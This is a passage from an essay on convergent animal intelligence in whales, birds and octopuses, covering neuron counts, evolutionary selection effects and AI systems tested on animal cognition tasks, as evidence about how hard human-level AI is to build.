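Orcas have more varied traditions. Different groups specialize in different prey, and their hunting techniques include sliding onto beaches to catch seals and swimming side by side to make a wave that washes a seal off an ice floe. Families also have their own sets of calls. Some of these differences could be genetic, because groups with different diets have often interbred very little. *Cetacean science does not have to be pseudo-science*, a 2001 commentary, argued that researchers had overstated the case for social learning in whales, including vocal learning in orcas. The evidence for vocal learning has improved since then. Bauer and colleagues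 describe orcas that lived with bottlenose dolphins and began to make dolphin-like sounds.

Humpback song is the clearest example of a tradition in whales. All the males in a population sing much the same song, which can last 10 to 30 minutes, and they change it together as the season goes on. In the South Pacific, new songs spread eastward from population to population, although few whales move between them. Genes cannot explain why living adults change their song together, so the males must be learning from what they hear. Humpbacks learn feeding techniques too. In 1980, observers in the Gulf of Maine first saw a whale slap the water with its tail before blowing bubbles around fish, and over the next few decades the habit spread mostly among whales that spent time together.

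These traditions show social learning, but they don't show that each generation builds on the last, as people do with technology. Humpback songs can become more complex for several years, but a simpler song from elsewhere then often replaces them.

### Structure in sperm whale codas and humpback song

Sperm whales exchange codas, short bursts of clicks with a recognizable rhythm. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analyzed nearly 9,000 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean. Researchers had previously sorted these codas into 21 types, but Sharma's team found that each coda combines one of 18 rhythms with one of five tempos. Whales also stretch or compress codas slightly, often matching another whale's changes, and sometimes add an extra click. The whales use well over a hundred combinations of these features.

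The team showed that codas vary along several dimensions and that whales combine them, so a coda could carry more information than previously thought. But calling this system a "phonetic alphabet", as the team did, could easily mislead, because they did not show that whales use different combinations to mean different things. When whales match tempo, for instance, they might be doing something more like singing in time than exchanging messages.

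In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported another way codas may vary. The clicks in a coda have one of two main frequency patterns, which the team compared to the vowels *a* and *i*, and the same rhythm can occur with either. Again, there is no known difference in meaning. Researchers could test for meaning by changing one feature of a coda, playing it to whales and seeing whether they respond differently.

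Inbal Arnon, Ellen Garland and colleagues looked for structure in eight years of humpback song from New Caledonia, also in 2025. They borrowed a method that human babies seem to use to find words in speech. Within a word, one syllable often predicts the next, but the end of a word is a poor guide to what follows. The team cut the songs wherever the next sound became hard to predict. The frequencies of the resulting pieces roughly followed Zipf's law, as words in human languages do:

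frequency of a piece ∝ 1 / its rank

The second most common piece therefore occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. A study of 16 whale species by Mason Youngblood, published at about the same time, found that in 11 of them longer sequences tend to consist of shorter sounds, another pattern common in human language.

Neither pattern requires meaning. Even random typing produces something close to Zipf's law if the space bar marks the ends of words, and shortening sounds in a long sequence saves time and effort whatever the sounds are for. Arnon and colleagues suggest that the Zipfian pattern arises because it makes a sequence easier to learn, so any system passed from one learner to the next may develop it. Humpback song would then have converged with language in how it is transmitted, but not in what it can express.

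### Manger's case against clever whales

The neuroanatomist Paul Manger has argued since 2006 that whales evolved large brains to keep warm. In Manger's account, the seas cooled sharply about 34 million years ago, and in response whales evolved brains with an unusually large share of glia, cells that support neurons and supposedly generate heat. Manger also argued that the whale cortex lacks the structure needed for complex thought, and that the behavioral evidence for whale intelligence is weak.

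Marino, Butti and colleagues (2008), in *A claim in search of evidence*, rejected all three claims. If whales needed bigger brains to keep warm, they should have evolved them when they first moved from land into water, but their brains did not become larger relative to their bodies then. Manger also took heat loss in water to be about 90 times as fast as in air, whereas measurements in living mammals suggest 1.6 to 4.5 times. Early toothed whales had larger brains for their size mainly because their bodies had shrunk. A smaller body loses heat faster, so shrinking would be an odd response to cold. Marino and colleagues think it more likely that the cooling changed the food supply, and that large brains helped toothed whales hunt by echolocation.

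They also objected that Manger had no evidence that glia produce the heat. Manger's team later partly answered this by finding that whale brains contain more of certain heat-producing proteins than the brains of hoofed mammals, in neurons as well as glia. This makes it more plausible that whale brains are good at producing heat, but does not show that they grew large for this purpose. Waugh and Thewissen's earlier date for the first enlargement also counts against Manger, although the oceans had been cooling gradually long before the sharp drop.

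Neither side in the dispute over behavior is disinterested. Herman and Reiss helped write the reply, and their experiments were part of the evidence in dispute. Güntürkün, who reviewed a longer critique that Manger published in 2013, took a middle position. He accepted many of Manger's criticisms and found no ability unique to dolphins, but he thought Manger had gone too far on some studies. In one, a dolphin that had learned to choose the larger of two quantities then had to learn to choose the smaller. Manger objected that it learned the new rule slowly. Güntürkün replied that the important result came afterwards, when the dolphin immediately applied the rule to quantities it had not practiced on. He concluded that dolphins are generalists that do well at almost everything researchers have tested.

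For the argument from convergence, whether dolphins are generalists matters more than whether they are unique. Observer selection does not guarantee that a planet with human observers will also have capable dolphins, whatever first made dolphin brains large. But if Manger were right that large whale brains evolved to produce heat, whale intelligence would be partly a side effect of life in cold water, and such brains might be rarer on planets without a similar pressure.

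### Intelligence without hands or fire

Dolphins have flippers instead of fingers and live in water, where nothing can burn. Even a dolphin as intelligent as a human could not make pottery, smelt metal or build a radio, so dolphins' lack of technology is almost useless as evidence about their intelligence. Suppose a species with a human-level brain but a dolphin's body and habitat had a 99% chance of never developing technology, and a less intelligent species had a 100% chance. By Bayes' theorem, finding no technology would reduce the odds of a human-level brain by only 1%. For a species with hands that had lived on land for just as long, the first figure might be 20%, and the same observation would divide those odds by five. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on their exact values.

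Dolphins' bodies could also have limited the evolution of their brains. A mutation that made an animal better at designing tools would be of little use if the animal couldn't hold them, so natural selection would not favor it. Dolphins' brains may have stopped short of ours because their bodies made further intelligence less useful, rather than because better brains are hard to evolve.

Some human abilities don't require hands, however, so their absence in dolphins would be more informative about dolphin intelligence. Dolphins have good vocal control, long memories and companions to talk to. If they also had human-level intelligence, we might expect them to describe absent things, explain a technique or pass on knowledge that grows over generations. Researchers have found no clear case of any of these in whales. They may have missed some, since they still don't know what most whale sounds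 mean, but decades of recordings make it a little less likely that whales have anything as flexible as human language.

Dolphins' bodies can't make tools, which matters more to astronomers than to people forecasting AI. A planet of intelligent dolphins would never send a radio signal, so astronomers need to know how often intelligence evolves in animals that can also build things. AI forecasters want to know how hard an intelligent brain is to produce, and a dolphin's brain is evidence about that even if its body can't make tools.

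## How close these animals come to human-level generality

Experiments with ravens, dolphins and octopuses are hard to compare because the animals differ in what they can perceive and handle, and in how much they want the reward. Counting neurons avoids this problem. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in an animal's pallium, which in mammals is mostly the cerebral cortex, predicts its abilities better than brain size does. Parrots have about as many of these neurons as some monkeys, and humans have more than twice as many as chimpanzees. Estimates for some whales differ by a factor of about ten.

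### Counting neurons

In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published neuron counts for 28 bird species. In these counts, according to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them were in the forebrain. The raven and macaw figures below come from the same counts. Most of the mammal figures come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, which Herculano-Houzel co-wrote. The highest whale figures come from *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) and *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019).

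| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the pallium or cortex (lower or only figure) | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion | |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion | |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | about 20 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
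| Bottlenose dolphin | 1,559 g | about 2 billion (predicted) | about 10 billion |
| Pilot whale | 2,800–3,600 g | 3 billion (predicted) | 37.2 billion |
| Orca | 6,000–6,200 g | 4.7 billion (predicted) | about 43 billion |
| Octopus | | 0.5 billion in the whole nervous system | |

The higher whale figures come from stereology. Researchers slice the brain, count the neurons in small samples of each slice under a microscope, and multiply the density by the volume of the cortex. Mortensen and colleagues did this for ten pilot whales from hunts in the Faroe Islands. They counted an average of 198 neurons per brain, so each neuron they counted represented nearly 190 million in the estimate.

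The lower figures depend on a newer method, the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind the tissue in detergent until only a suspension of cell nuclei remains, stir it, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples. An antibody that sticks to neurons then shows what share of the nuclei came from them. The minke whale team processed half the brain of one whale this way and doubled the result. For dolphins, pilot whales and orcas, the lower figures are only predictions, from a formula fitted to the whales' hoofed relatives:

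cortical neurons = e^17.052 × (brain mass in grams)^0.6

The two methods roughly agree about humans, so their disagreement about whales needs explaining. The minke whale team thinks the older studies sampled too little. The earlier minke study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted no more than 215 neurons per brain. This criticism is fair, but small samples should produce errors in both directions, not consistently high counts. The counts for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons.

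The newer method could also undercount neurons. If the antibody missed most of the neurons in a whale's cortex, the researchers would have counted them as other cells. The team points out that its total for other cells roughly matches the older study's, but this is a poor check because 10 billion misclassified neurons would barely change a total of 133 billion. The antibody did label 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, which is more reassuring.

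The orca figure has a more specific problem because Ridgway and colleagues averaged neuron density across six layers of cortex without weighting the layers by thickness. The outermost layer is thick and has only about 500 neurons per cubic millimeter, but it counted as much as the second layer, which has about 37,000. Ridgway and colleagues also doubt another team's stereological count, which gave the small harbor porpoise nearly as many cortical neurons as a human.

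The lower figures look more plausible for now, but they depend heavily on one baleen whale. An older count in fin whales gave a density between the two minke estimates. Paul Manger, who co-wrote the recount, argues against high intelligence in whales, and a low count would support his argument. Applying the fractionator to a few dolphin brains would do much to settle the question.

### What a neuron count can predict

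If the higher figures are right, pilot whales have about twice as many cortical neurons as humans, so having a lot of neurons is not enough for human-level generality. If the lower figures are right, a bottlenose dolphin has about as many as a macaw, and humans have far more than any other animal in the table, which would fit the idea that human intelligence comes largely from having more neurons. The human cortex has about as many neurons as expected for a primate cortex of its mass, so our ancestors may not have needed a new kind of brain.

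*Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more pallial neurons were also more innovative. But there are exceptions, such as performance on the cylinder task, in which an animal has to reach food in a transparent tube by going around to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. Ravens and their close relatives succeed about 96% of the time. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports an average of 45% for parrots, although the two groups have similar brain sizes and neuron densities.

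Comparisons between distant groups are riskier. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron counts for dinosaurs and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) reject this in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. They point out that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a large animal may have many neurons without being especially clever. Some small-brained fish also match large-brained animals on particular cognitive tests.

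Neurons in a minke whale's cortex have fewer branches and fewer points of contact than those in a giraffe's, so each may process less information. An octopus has nearly half as many neurons as a raven has in its pallium, but most of them are in its arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts only 45 to 50 million in the central brain, with about 30,000 nerve fibers connecting the brain, optic lobes and arms. An octopus therefore probably cannot use most of its neurons on one problem.

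### Macphail's hypothesis

An animal could have a billion neurons and use them all for a few specialized tasks, so researchers have to study behavior to find out whether crows or dolphins have anything like general intelligence. Gogola and colleagues note that intelligence has no agreed definition, and adopt one based on breadth, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

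In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that no evidence ruled out the hypothesis that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. If a monkey beat a goldfish at a task, the goldfish might have seen the objects less clearly, found the response harder to make or cared less about the food. Macphail called such differences contextual variables. He thought all vertebrates learn mainly by forming associations, and that humans differ because only they have language. Two critics dismissed the hypothesis as "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition", as Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) recall in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*.

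If Macphail was right, most of the evidence from convergence would disappear. Crows would be no more intelligent than pigeons or trout, so intelligence would not have evolved again in crows. It would have evolved once in vertebrates, in their common ancestor, and the only later advance would be human language. Both steps are in our own ancestry, so observer selection could conceal how improbable they were. Octopuses would be the only remaining case of a separate origin.

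The evidence mostly contradicts Macphail. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from studies of birds that species do differ and that some of their behavior needs more than associative learning. *Arthropod Intelligence?* gives the example of sorting pictures into two categories, which monkeys learn faster if a single feature decides the answer, because they can ignore everything else, while pigeons learn no faster. Differences in eyesight or hunger do not easily explain this result, because the comparison is between two tasks within each species.

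Macphail's warning that animals can fail a task for reasons other than low intelligence is still useful. Parrots might fail the cylinder task because they explore with their beaks, not because they lack self-control, and they scored at chance on the test battery that ravens passed. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* suggests that his hypothesis that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence may be impossible to disprove, since another contextual variable could always turn up. But the more kinds of task on which crows do well and pigeons do badly, the more separate explanations the hypothesis requires.

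### Whether one ability underlies many

*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that researchers have often tested each species in the crow family on its specialty, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food storing in scrub-jays. Adding up these achievements could make a family of specialists look like a family of generalists. The experiments on numbers, brackets and geometry in carrion crows are better evidence of generality, because wild crows have no obvious use for those skills.

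People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, which psychologists call the general factor, captures much of the variation. In a 2017 review of the animal evidence, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found fairly good support for a similar factor in rodents and primates, but fewer and less consistent data for other groups. A 2020 analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found weaker support, with an average correlation of only about 0.19 across 555 comparisons between tasks.

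Even a strong general factor would not show that a species has general intelligence. It measures whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others, which could happen because some mice are healthier or less frightened than others. A species could also have a single flexible learning system and show no general factor, if that system worked equally well in every member. A better test of generality is whether one animal can solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems. Alex the parrot and Herman's dolphins are still among the best examples, though they had years of teaching.

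### The case for a break between humans and other animals

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that the human mind differs in kind from the minds of all other animals. They accepted that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but thought that only humans reason about relations between relations. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although the objects look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues traced many other differences, including those in language and causal understanding, to this one.

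The usual test is relational matching. The animal sees a card with two identical shapes and has to choose another card with two identical shapes, even though the shapes are new. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed. The crows had practiced matching cards that shared a color, shape or number of items, but nobody had trained them to match relations.

Penn and colleagues had already suggested how an animal might pass such tests without analogy. A card with two identical shapes has less variety than a card with two different ones, so an animal could match the amount of variety. If the crows did this, their achievement would be smaller, but they still applied the idea to new pictures unprompted. Matching variety would not solve an analogy between keys and passwords, and no animal has shown that it can handle analogies between such different subjects.

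Another proposal attributes the difference to memory. In 2017, Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals had to tell sequences apart. Animals often confused red-then-green with green-then-red, sometimes after thousands of trials, while people learned such tasks within tens of trials. The researchers' model, which assumes that each event leaves a fading trace and that animals have no separate record of the order, predicted the animals' scores with an average error of about 6%. An animal with such a memory would struggle with grammar, long plans and recipes.

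Herman's dolphins used word order to interpret commands, which is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. They had extensive training and the commands were short, so dolphins may still be much worse at sequences than people, but that would be a difference of degree.

If memory for sequences is the main human advantage, human-level intelligence could be very hard to evolve but much easier to build. Evolution might have needed great luck to produce this memory, while engineers can provide it with almost no effort, since a computer can store the order of a million items exactly.

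### What other animals lack

These animals most clearly lack open-ended language. Many animals use signals, and some parrots and dolphins have learned artificial ones, but no animal is known to combine a limited set of signals into an unlimited range of new messages on any subject. No animal has shown that it can apply abstract relations freely across unrelated subjects either. These two limits may be connected. Chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" did better at relational matching than chimpanzees that had not, which suggests that having a symbol for a relation makes the relation easier to think about.

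Cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last, is at most rudimentary in other animals. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues showed that bumblebees can learn from a trained bee how to solve a two-step puzzle that untrained colonies had failed to solve in up to 24 days. A bee's brain has about a million neurons, so an animal evidently doesn't need great intelligence to learn from others what it could not invent. Human culture, however, keeps growing in every field. This complicates the comparison, because some of the difference between an educated adult and a raven comes from the adult having been taught discoveries that other people made over thousands of years.

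The human abilities these animals lack, such as algebra, could have come from one modest change to an ape's brain or from several unlikely ones. Evidence from crows and dolphins cannot show which, because neither lineage has developed those abilities. It can only help explain how animals come to solve new problems, learn rules and use simple symbols.

### Whether the abilities animals share are the hard part of AGI

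Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with human-level generality. People who think it is far off have often said that AI lacks two abilities, learning from few examples and reasoning about causes. One reply is that if evolution has produced these abilities repeatedly, they are unlikely to be what makes AGI difficult. Each version of DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained on the equivalent of up to 200 years of play. A dolphin can learn a new game from a trainer in minutes, although nothing in its ancestors' lives resembled a trainer. Many animals also solve puzzles that seem to require some grasp of cause and effect.

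The reply depends on how often these abilities evolved independently. Fish and bees also learn some things quickly, so fast learning may go back to a very early ancestor. Fast learning in birds and mammals would then have a single origin, on the human line. Octopuses are somewhat better evidence of a separate origin because their lineage split off before vertebrates existed, but they too inherited neurons and possibly the basic mechanisms of learning. Causal reasoning is more likely to have evolved separately in crows and apes, because their common ancestor had such a small brain, but it is less certain that they have it, since learned associations explain many of the results.

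Fast learning in animals also depends on what evolution has prepared them to learn. A rat can learn to avoid a flavor after being sick once, but it has great difficulty learning that a light or a noise predicts sickness. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that rats readily connect tastes with illness and sounds with electric shocks, but not tastes with shocks or sounds with illness. Because natural selection had in effect done some of the learning already, a fair comparison with AI would have to include some of that evolution.

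Large language models have since tested the reply. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn some new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, an ability called few-shot learning. It had trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. As the convergence argument would suggest, few-shot learning turned out not to need a special breakthrough, but AI systems have so far acquired it by training on far more data than any animal could experience.

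An ability that evolved often may still be difficult to engineer. Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could play good checkers, but it was hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought only recently. Repeated evolution shows that an ability does not require astronomical luck, given a suitable starting point, but it is much weaker evidence of how much work engineers will have to do.

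### AI systems on animal tests

In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues gave AI programs tests designed for animals. Their Animal-AI testbed is a simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and food. It has 900 tasks, many adapted from real experiments, such as going around a transparent barrier or remembering food that has rolled out of sight. Entrants to a competition could train their programs in the arena but did not see the tests beforehand. The best program passed about 44% of the tests. In a later comparison, children aged six to ten did about as well as leading entrants on simple navigation but clearly better on detours and hidden objects.

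Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues then let several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, control the animal in the same arena without extra training. Though trained only on text and pictures, the models could do some of the tasks, but children still beat them. In work presented at a 2025 conference, Santhosh Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Apple gave similar models a set of spatial tests. The models scored near chance on several classic tests from animal research, such as finding a shortcut through a familiar place.

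In a larger 2025 study, Yijiang Li and colleagues compared 230 models on abilities that develop early in children, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist. Larger models were much better than smaller ones at advanced reasoning, but their advantage was smaller or absent on some of these basic abilities.

The systems in the arena and the spatial tests date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable, so those scores don't show the limit of what AI can do. In November 2025 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that uses the company's Gemini model to act in three-dimensional video games. It completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and could carry some skills over to games it had not trained on. These games require much of the same navigation and object handling as the animal tests.

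The pattern of abilities is more informative than the scores. AI systems learned to write essays, program and prove theorems while they still had trouble with tasks that a crow can do. Animals show the opposite pattern. Engineers evidently did not have to match a crow's abilities before they could build something that uses language, so intelligence does not have to develop in the order in which it evolved. However, language models learned from text that humans had already written, so their success does not show that language was easy to evolve.

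### Whether an animal's kind of intelligence can grow into ours

Shulman and Bostrom raise a further objection to using animals as evidence. A crow may behave much as our ancestors did but have a brain that works differently in ways nobody has noticed. Its design might be good enough for a crow but impossible to extend to human level. They compare this to chess programs, which outplay every human but whose methods are of little use for anything else. If the intelligence of crows or octopuses can't be extended to human level, we can infer little from how easily it evolved about how easily ours could have.

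They add that a dead end could also block other routes to human-level intelligence. Suppose that several designs for a nervous system are possible, that only a few can develop into human-level intelligence, and that whichever evolves first takes over all the habitats. Most planets might then fill up with fairly clever animals that evolved convergently but never became intelligent enough to study that convergence.

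Neuron counts can test part of this objection. Among hoofed mammals, species with larger brains have less densely packed neurons. If whales follow the same formula, a whale would need a brain of about 48 kilograms, six times the weight of a sperm whale's, to have as many cortical neurons as a human. The formula was not meant for brains that large, but it shows how a design that works well at one size can become extremely inefficient at another.

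Birds have small brains with densely packed neurons. If a macaw's brain could grow without its neurons becoming less dense, its pallium would have as many neurons as the human cerebral cortex when the whole brain weighed about 180 grams, less than half the weight of a chimpanzee's brain. Flying birds cannot easily carry that much extra weight or find the food to fuel it, so flight may limit their intelligence more than the design of their brains does. Nobody knows whether a bird's pallium would still work well with eight times as many neurons, because the connections between distant regions would also have to grow.

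More neurons might not make a crow's intelligence more general, just as a faster computer makes a chess program better only at chess. The best evidence against this objection is that crows and parrots already apply what they learn to problems very different from those they face in the wild, which a chess program cannot do at any speed. The objection therefore seems weakest for birds, stronger for dolphins if the low estimates of their neuron counts are right, and strongest for octopuses, which have small central brains, uninsulated nerve fibers and limited connections between the brain and the arms. Unfortunately, octopuses are also the animals whose intelligence evolved most independently of ours.

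## What selection effects could still hide

Observer selection does not guarantee that crows, dolphins or octopuses become intelligent, but these animals share our planet and early animal ancestors, and mostly became intelligent in the same era as we did. If humans needed a very lucky planet, ancestry or era to become intelligent, we were bound to find that we had it, and these animals had it too.

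Page allowed for this by adding that evolutionary steps outside our own lineage can be called probable only on planets where the earlier steps have already happened. Octopus intelligence, for example, is evidence about what tends to evolve on a planet that already has oxygen, neurons and a suitable worm-like ancestor.

### A planet that stayed habitable

Intelligent life took 3 or 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the planet had to stay habitable throughout. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, explains why such long habitability is surprising. The Sun has brightened by about 30% in that time. If 25% more carbon left the air, oceans and soils than entered them, the oceans could freeze within a few million years.

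To find out how much luck was involved, Tyrrell simulated 100,000 planets and gave each a random set of climate feedbacks, which either amplify a change in temperature or counteract it. He ran each planet 100 times, with a new starting temperature and new random shocks each time. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10°C and 60°C for 3 billion years. About 9% of the planets succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded in all 100 runs. Eos, an Earth-science magazine, reports that a planet that had succeeded in one run had a 39% chance of succeeding in the next.

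Only 1.45% of all runs succeeded, whereas the survivors would have a 39% chance of succeeding if their history started again. This means that they usually had helpful feedbacks, but would still fail more often than not. The success rate changed greatly when Tyrrell varied the assumptions, so 1.45% is not a reliable estimate for real planets, but the conclusion that both feedbacks and luck matter held in all 37 variations.

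We can't tell from Earth's history how dangerous planets usually are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) examines how large a catastrophe could have struck at each point in the past and still left observers today. Observers can't evolve on a planet that a disaster recently sterilized, however common such disasters are, so the lack of one in Earth's recent past is poor evidence that they are rare.

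Earth's oxygen may also have been luck. Large, active animals need it, and the kind of photosynthesis that releases it evolved only once, in the ancestors of cyanobacteria. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, suggests that this innovation was unlikely and that most planets with bacteria never get an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Watson also discusses a proposal that severe ice ages, the last global one about 635 million years ago, helped animals evolve by isolating small populations in the few habitable places.

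In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative in which none of these steps was improbable. In their account, complex life appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for it, and each innovation followed once conditions allowed. However many intelligent species Earth had, they couldn't help us choose between these accounts, because they would all depend on the same oxygen, as crows, octopuses and humans do.

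### An ancestor with the right parts

Neurons are the most obvious trait that all these animals inherited, but a less visible one could matter as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the common ancestor of octopuses and humans may have had some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism that every large brain later needed. This mechanism might have had no visible effect in that ancestor, a tiny worm.

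Suppose that nervous systems evolve on most planets with life, but nearly all kinds work poorly above a certain size. On one planet in a billion, a kind evolves that still works well when it is larger. Every observer would descend from animals with that kind of nervous system, and so would all the other animals on the observer's planet. Several of these lineages might evolve large brains quite easily, and the observer might wrongly conclude that large brains are easy to evolve anywhere.

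Lineweaver makes a broader version of this argument. Animals that evolved eyes separately had shared a lineage for about 3.5 billion years and been apart for only about 500 million, or roughly 12% of their history. They had inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and the same ways of altering a head. Lineweaver calls these inherited options "toggle switches" and thinks they explain why dolphins and humans both evolved large brains. If so, dolphins are weak evidence about aliens, which would have inherited different switches or none.

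The 12% figure makes the problem look bigger than it is, because our ancestors spent most of those 3.5 billion years as single cells. How much of the route to complex cognition came after two lineages split matters more, and dolphins and humans gained most of their relative brain size after their lineages split. The toggle switches are harder to dismiss, since they could have made that growth easy. But then the luck would be in the origin of the switches, and a lineage that had them could still easily evolve from a small brain to a large one.

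A trait that evolved only once may not have needed luck. Lineweaver notes that heads evolved only in animals, but allows that the first animals with heads may have kept heads from evolving again in other lineages. Any creature evolving its first crude neurons today would have to compete with fish and insects that already have good ones. Mills and colleagues add that a trait may have had other origins that left no trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and this seemed unique until biologists recognized that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

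Even if comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which biologists still dispute, the wormlike ancestor could have had a rare kind of neuron or a rare way of connecting neurons.

The ancestors of octopuses split from ours before vertebrates existed, so what octopuses do can't require any trait unique to vertebrates. Planning or abstract reasoning could still require the vertebrate pallium or enlarged set of microRNAs, because nobody has shown that octopuses do these as well as crows. It therefore remains a serious possibility that intelligence evolved repeatedly only because a shared ancestor happened to evolve a trait it needed. For abilities found only in birds and mammals, that ancestor could have lived as recently as 320 million years ago.

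### The end-Cretaceous extinction

Birds and mammals also share an era. An asteroid killed every dinosaur except some of the birds 66 million years ago. *Necdin*, a review of a protein found in neurons, gives mammals from the age of dinosaurs an EQ of about 0.25, a quarter of the average for living mammals.

Some people conclude that dinosaurs kept other animals from evolving greater intelligence, and that their extinction allowed birds and mammals to do so at the same time. On this view, the survivors' descendants then competed, so an improvement in one group put pressure on the other. Ravens and elephants would then be intelligent for the same reason that we are, and birds and mammals should count as one case instead of two.

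The fossils give this argument only partial support. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues examined CT scans of newly discovered skulls from the first 10 million years after the impact. Mammals' brains had become smaller relative to their bodies, because body size increased faster than brain size. Several lineages independently evolved much larger relative brain sizes, but not until the Eocene. According to Science News' *Mammals’ bodies outpaced their brains right after the dinosaurs died*, the team thinks that mammals first spread into empty habitats, where size and strength were more useful, and that competition favored bigger brains once those habitats filled up. The extinction could still have been necessary, but its effect on brains was slow and indirect.

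The timing also differs between lineages. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* dates the first brains above 700 grams to about 32 million years ago in whales but only 1.8 million years ago in the human line. *Multiphase progenetic development shaped the brain of flying archosaurs* finds that relative brain size in the bird lineage rose in several stages, beginning in small dinosaurs before the asteroid impact, although bird brains diversified further in shape after the extinction.

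The claim that birds and mammals drove each other's intelligence is weaker still. Pigeons, frogs and lizards have lived alongside mammals for just as long without becoming as clever as crows. New Caledonian crows and keas live on islands that had no native land mammals except bats when people arrived, though the birds' ancestors may have been intelligent before reaching the islands.

Even if the extinction was necessary, it probably didn't require extreme luck. Asteroids of that size seem to hit Earth once every hundred million to several hundred million years, so we should expect at least one in half a billion years of animal life. The impact had to be severe enough to remove the dinosaurs without killing everything else, and its location and season may have affected which animals survived. These requirements make a suitable impact less likely, but nowhere near as unlikely as the one-in-10^1000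 luck of Hard Intelligence. The extinction also only created an opportunity for birds and mammals, which each had to evolve the brains to use it. Most of the evidence suggests that they evolved their main brain circuits separately.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to octopuses, because they evolved in the sea and had little contact with land animals. It still applies in part, since the same extinction killed the ammonites (shelled relatives of octopuses) and the last giant marine reptiles, and whales later became major predators of cephalopods. But fishes were already putting pressure on cephalopods in the age of dinosaurs. If the worn jaws of giant octopuses from 100 to 72 million years ago really are a sign of intelligence, octopus intelligence began before the asteroid.

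### Why there is no second technological species

If these lineages share a lucky planet, ancestor or era, intelligence would look easier to evolve than it is. Pre-emption would make it look harder. If the first technological species takes over the planet, it may prevent a second from evolving, and observers will then find themselves alone even where human-level intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have already caused mass extinctions and taken the role of dominant tool-user.

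We should expect to be alone even without pre-emption, because our species is so young. Suppose that, once a planet has animals like crows and dolphins, a new human-level species evolves on average every 10 million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. The chance that another such species would have appeared in that time is

1 − e^(−0.3/10), or about 3%.

We would therefore have a 97% chance of seeing no second species if human-level intelligence evolved this easily, and an almost 100% chance if it were extremely hard. Because these probabilities are so close, the absence of a second species tells us almost nothing about how hard intelligence is to evolve. We also could not expect to find an earlier technological species if the first one always takes over, because its members would be asking this question instead of us.

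Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious candidates, though researchers still debate whether we caused their disappearance. Like chimpanzees, they are too closely related to us to be good evidence of an independent origin. Mills and colleagues also note that an industrial civilization from tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no evidence we could recognize. This possibility is a reason for caution about calling humans the first, but it isn't evidence that an earlier civilization existed.

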